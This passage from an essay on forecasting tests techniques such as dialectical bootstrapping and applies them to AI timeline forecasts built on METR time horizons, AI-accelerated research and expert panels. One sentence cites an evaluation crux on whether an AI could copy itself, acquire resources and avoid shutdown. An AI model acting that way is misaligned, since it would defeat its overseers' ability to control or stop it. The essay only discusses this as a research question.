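Finally, a forecaster's ticking a box to report using a method is weak evidence of having used it. For comparison classes, Karvetski and colleagues could check the ticks against the text. Use of comparison classes had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy when a program measured it from the text, but only 0.15 when forecasters reported it themselves, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.29 with each other. Nobody has published a similar check for "other perspectives", so the bad result might reflect the thinking, the situation or careless ticking.

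The tournament results on open-mindedness also seem to conflict. Chang and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and scores on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, which asks people how far they agree with statements about considering evidence against their beliefs. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) used the same kind of questionnaire with 743 forecasters from the first two years and found that more open-minded people tended to be more accurate. The correlation with Brier scores, where lower is better, was −0.10.

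We would expect both results if the link is real but tiny. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 as statistically significant requires about 780 people, and the yearly analyses in Chang and colleagues had between 182 and 348. For comparison, Mellers and colleagues found correlations of 0.22 for intelligence and 0.49 for how often people updated their forecasts. A questionnaire also doesn't directly measure the behavior the commandment recommends. People can sincerely agree that they should consider opposing evidence and then fail to do it when answering a question about Syria.

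### Arguing with one's own first guess

Laboratory experiments come closer to the behavior, because they can instruct people to oppose their own view. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed a technique called dialectical bootstrapping, which has four steps:

1. Assume that your first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of a few reasons why it could be.
3. Consider whether those reasons make it too high or too low.
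4. Make a second estimate from this new perspective.

The final answer is the average of the two estimates. It can be more accurate than the first estimate even when the second is worse. If the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 110, the average is closer to the true value whenever the second estimate is between 70 and 110. In general, a second estimate that errs in the opposite direction helps if its error is less than three times that of the first.

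Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half of them then followed the four steps, while the other half just guessed again. Averaging each student's two guesses reduced the error by 4.1% in the first group and 0.3% in the second. Averaging a student's guess with that of a random other student reduced the error by 7.1%, so a second guess made using the four steps helped a little over half as much as another student's guess. About a quarter of those who followed the steps became less accurate.

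The contrast between 4.1% and 0.3% may come from how the researchers measured the benefit of averaging. They calculated how much it helped on each date, then took each student's median. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, pointed out that students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, against less than 1% for the others. Each repeat counts as a gain of zero, and enough zeros between the gains and the losses can make the median zero. This happened for 29 of the 51 students, regardless of how much they had gained on other dates.

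White and Antonakis compared each student's median error before and after averaging the student's two guesses. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 to about 126. On this measure, averaging two guesses reduced the error, but the dialectical instructions did not reduce it further.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage depends on the measure. They defended their measure by arguing that people are reluctant to change their answers and that a technique should get credit for overcoming this. That is reasonable if changing the answer improves it. But forecasters mostly want smaller errors, and the technique's instructions did not clearly produce smaller errors than a plain second guess.

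Herzog and Hertwig's 2009 paper also mentions a study closer to Tetlock and Gardner's commandment. People forecast the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election from their own perspective and from that of someone unlike them, much as a dove might try to predict what a hawk would say. The paper reports similar gains but gives no figures. The study still averaged the two forecasts, whereas Tetlock and Gardner want a conditional synthesis.

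The third step can do harm. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies, with 8,465 people, on the effect of having people decide which way their first guess was wrong. Most of the questions were about percentages, such as how many survey respondents preferred politics to sports. Everyone guessed twice, but before the second guess some people had to say whether their first was too high or too low. In the laboratory version, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess 55% of the time without this question and 49% with it. When people predicted the margins of basketball games, the figures were 55% and 50%.

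The question made people more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than their first. Without it, they mostly shifted toward the middle of the scale, which was usually wise because about three-quarters of first guesses were too extreme. In the basketball study, the question raised the share of second guesses that were more extreme than the first from 30% to 44%.

This suggested that the question would help when the true answer is extreme, and the sixth study confirmed it. For facts such as the share of people who had tried bungee jumping (5%) or had a TV (95%), the question raised the average's success rate from 53% to 58%. For facts with moderate answers, it lowered the rate from 51% to 48%.

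Gaertig and Simmons had people choose whether their first estimate was too high or too low, but did not ask for the reasons that should inform that choice. Their results still make it sensible to write down the reasons first and base the second estimate on them, without forcing an early choice.

None of these experiments asked for the probability of an event, but the same problem could arise with probabilities, since many tournament questions are about unlikely events. One question in 2019 was whether an earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or more would strike anywhere in the world within about five months. Suppose the right answer is 5% and a forecaster starts at 10%. If imagining the case for an earthquake leads to a second estimate of 20%, the average is 15%, which is less accurate than the first estimate.

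## Opposing forces in forecasts of AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined level of capability. People who have read the same evidence give very different dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put a similar milestone at 2050.

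Much of the argument is about the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in a test, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the time at which the predicted chance is 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, however long the model takes.

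### Forces for speed

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached up to 27 hours. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

A second sign of speed is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its makers train it for particular uses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

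It is not clear how much faster progress this implies. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once and used spare computing power. If so, the rapid fall is partly catch-up and may not last. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve problems. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), broad capability indexes show no matching break in trend.

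AI may also be speeding up AI research. METR studied this at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that progress there was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

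OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, in which case researchers' new AI assistants would explain less of the speedup.

Revenue is another force speeding up AI progress, because it pays for chips and staff. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026.

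These forces overlap heavily. If AI is already speeding up research, the 3.6-month doubling time reflects that help, as well as the chips that revenue has paid for. A forecaster who starts from that trend and then moves the forecast date earlier for each force is double counting. Only a further increase in AI's help or in spending is a reason to expect shorter doubling times.

### Forces for delay

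The main physical limits are computing power, electricity and data. Developers can't buy more chips than are made, new power plants take years to build, and the supply of good human writing to train on is limited. *METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Reinforcement learning used to take up a small share of computing budgets, so developers could expand it much faster than the budgets themselves. Once it takes up a large share, it can only grow about as fast as total computing power. The post predicted the slowdown for 2026 or 2027. It put growth in horizons at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

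Research may also have diminishing returns, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no strong sign of this at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), however, says that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

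The best-documented force for delay is the gap between tests and real output. A September 2026 MIT Sloan article describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Something after the coding stage, such as code review or deciding what to build, was holding releases back.

AI companies see a similar gap. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those from internal data on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is widening.

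### A worked forecast

Suppose the question is when a public model will reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, on METR's tests. Getting there from 27 hours takes log₂(2,000/27), or about 6.2, doublings. That would take 22 months at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or 45 months at half that pace.

The slow story is plausible because its doubling time of 7.2 months is close to the average for 2019 to 2025. If a forecaster gives the fast story a 60% chance and the slow one 40%, the chance of reaching 2,000 hours within 36 months is 60%. The average time is 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 45, or about 31 months, which matches neither story.

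Neither story will be exactly right, so the forecaster should spread probability around each date. With a standard deviation of six months for each, the chance of arrival within 36 months is 62%, and the chance of arrival between months 28 and 34 is only about 10%.

The forecaster can then check which disagreements matter:

- *Further acceleration.* If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the fast story would take 17 months instead of 22. This hardly affects a question about 36 months.
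- *Errors in the starting point.* ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace.
- *The doubling time.* Halving the pace adds 22 months, far more than either of the others.

So people who disagree about this question should mostly argue about whether the doubling time will stay near 3.6 months.

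A signpost can help to settle that. In a year, the horizon grows about tenfold in the fast story and about threefold in the slow one. The forecaster could write down that growth of at least sixfold by December 2027 has an 85% chance in the fast story and a 15% chance in the slow one. If that growth happens, the probability of the fast story rises from 60% to 89%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 21%.

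The signpost should measure growth on an unchanged set of tasks. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so it is much more robust than the horizons themselves. But METR has found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and in its January 2026 version it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal proportional increases in the horizon are not equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason to distrust the oldest part of the trend more than the recent part.

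### Why this is not a date for general AI

Forecasters could predict the 2,000-hour horizon correctly and still not know when AI could do a year of any professional's work. METR's headline trend comes largely from software tasks with checkable answers, which developers can train models on automatically by rewarding right answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with less checkable answers.

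The models did less well in METR's own trials of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The forecaster can roughly estimate this gap for AI research. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on research tasks of around three hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tests. This is a ninefold difference, or 3.2 doublings. If it stays constant, agents reach a 2,000-hour horizon on real research after about 34 months in the fast story and 68 in the slow one. With the same weights and spread as before, the chance that they reach it within 36 months is 39%, compared with 62% on the tests. If Naam is right that the gap is widening,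 39% is too high. AI research is also only a narrow part of what people mean by general AI.

### How one group changed its mind

The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. When its forecasters change their forecast dates, they publish their reasons, so readers can see which forces led to the change.

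The group's forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that they moved to later dates during 2025. In December 2025, they introduced a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model did, mostly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

By spring 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up. The forecasters now estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by a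 new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

In August the dates moved only slightly earlier, but the method changed. The group was unsure what horizon full automation required, or whether any horizon would be enough. It gave more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters then adjusted the model's results by hand. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for data shortages and unnoticed mistakes in the model.

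The largest move came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. All the forecasters now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

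In December 2025 the group gave less weight to AI's help with AI research, and eleven months later that same force surprised it. Revising the forecast was reasonable if METR is right, but the new date depends heavily on one redacted report. Lifland and colleagues support the date with several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Because some of these extrapolations use Anthropic's own figures on automation or its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from different sources.

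The group also assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A forecast of when these systems will actually arrive has to account for any deliberate slowdown.

### What the panels did

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its spring 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the work in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

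Both superforecasters and experts had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer, but superforecasters, who had previously expected slower progress than experts, had raised theirs about twice as much. Superforecasters also expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected.

The superforecasters' near-term forecasts were still too low. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median superforecaster expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

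*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical, discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Unlike a survey, the collaboration asked participants to answer each other's arguments. They also had to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, much like the signposts of the fifth commandment.

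The worried group's median ended at 20% and the skeptics' at 0.12%, and neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30% for a broader set of severe harms from AI. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed, but events before 2030 could do little to settle it.

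### The track record so far

Epoch AI and two partner groups surveyed 421 people, most with some experience in AI, and scored their forecasts for 2025. The first five rows below are benchmarks, and the revenue is annualized.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
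| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of the forecasts were very good, and two were too high. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of results was little evidence of whose long-range forecast was right.

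Todd's review covers 18 months and finds more consistent errors. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

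An earlier test supports the same conclusion. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting existential risks and related questions. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and experts gave it 8.6%, but it did so in July 2025.

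Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), called the forecast much too conservative. But the uncertainty range for that measurement was 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks, is close to the original forecast.

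### Why superforecasters were too slow

One explanation is that forecasters applied the fifth commandment poorly. A forecaster who looks for a counterforce will always find one, and may give a weak one as much weight as a strong trend. In Epoch AI's survey, for example, some people expected low published scores on Cybench because companies would be reluctant to report a high score, which would show that a model was dangerous. It was sensible to consider this reluctance, but it had much less effect than they thought.

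The other explanation is that forecasters started from the wrong base rate. Superforecasters built their record on world politics, where assuming little change is often wise, and most technologies have spread more slowly than AI. In the same survey, many people who forecast revenue seem to have assumed it would double or triple each year, but it grew nearly fivefold. That assumption would have made their forecasts too low even if they hadn't overrated any counterforce.

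Todd describes a third way to be too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at its faster recent pace or return to the older one. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, which is the 31-month mistake from the worked example.

We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right for superforecasters. Their forecast of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. They could have reached it by relying on that old base rate, or by starting from a four-month doubling time and cutting the pace by about 40% because of limits on computing power. Having many questions doesn't add much independent evidence, because one unexpectedly fast trend in AI would make most of the forecasts too low at once.

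To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need forecasters to write down the trend they start from before listing any forces, and then how much each force changes their forecast. If the starting numbers were already too low, the error came from the base rates. If the starting numbers were about right and the adjustments made the forecasts too low, the forecasters gave the counterforces too much weight.
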